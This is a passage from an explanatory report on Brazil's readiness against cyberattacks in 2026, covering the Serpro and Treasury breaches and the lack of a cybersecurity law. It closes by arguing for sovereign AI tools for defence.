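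In June, a security official in the Brazilian president's office said the country was not in a fragile position (Lacombe, 2026, *Brasil não é Estado frágil diante de ameaças digitais*). The army and Rio de Janeiro's industry federation held a cyber-defence exercise in September (Rocha, 2026, *Exército e Firjan realizam exercício de defesa do Hemisfério Sul contra ciberataques*). In early November, a director of the state company Serpro revealed an "unprecedented" attack on the government's online services and said Serpro had withstood it, but gave no details of the systems affected or any damage (Queiroz, 2026, *Serpro revela "ataque sem precedentes" ao Gov.br*). On 12 November, the Treasury disclosed a separate attack that affected 30,000 user registrations and 4,000 keys for Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system. Neither Serpro nor the Treasury is known to have blamed AI.

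Brazil still had no general cybersecurity law on 3 December, according to *Brasil lidera detecções de ataques sem marco legal de cibersegurança* (2026), a Jornal de Brasília column based on the views of two company heads. It is unclear what South Africa and Argentina have done since September to prepare for AI-assisted attacks.

After the Treasury attack, an expert quoted in Brasil de Fato's *Brasil precisa de uma inteligência artificial de fronteira para proteger nossos dados* (2026) called for a Brazilian frontier model to protect the country's data. Defenders need AI tools that a foreign supplier can't withdraw, but Brazil's planned supercomputer is far too small to train a frontier model. Ministries could use already available models to search their own systems for exposed credentials this month.
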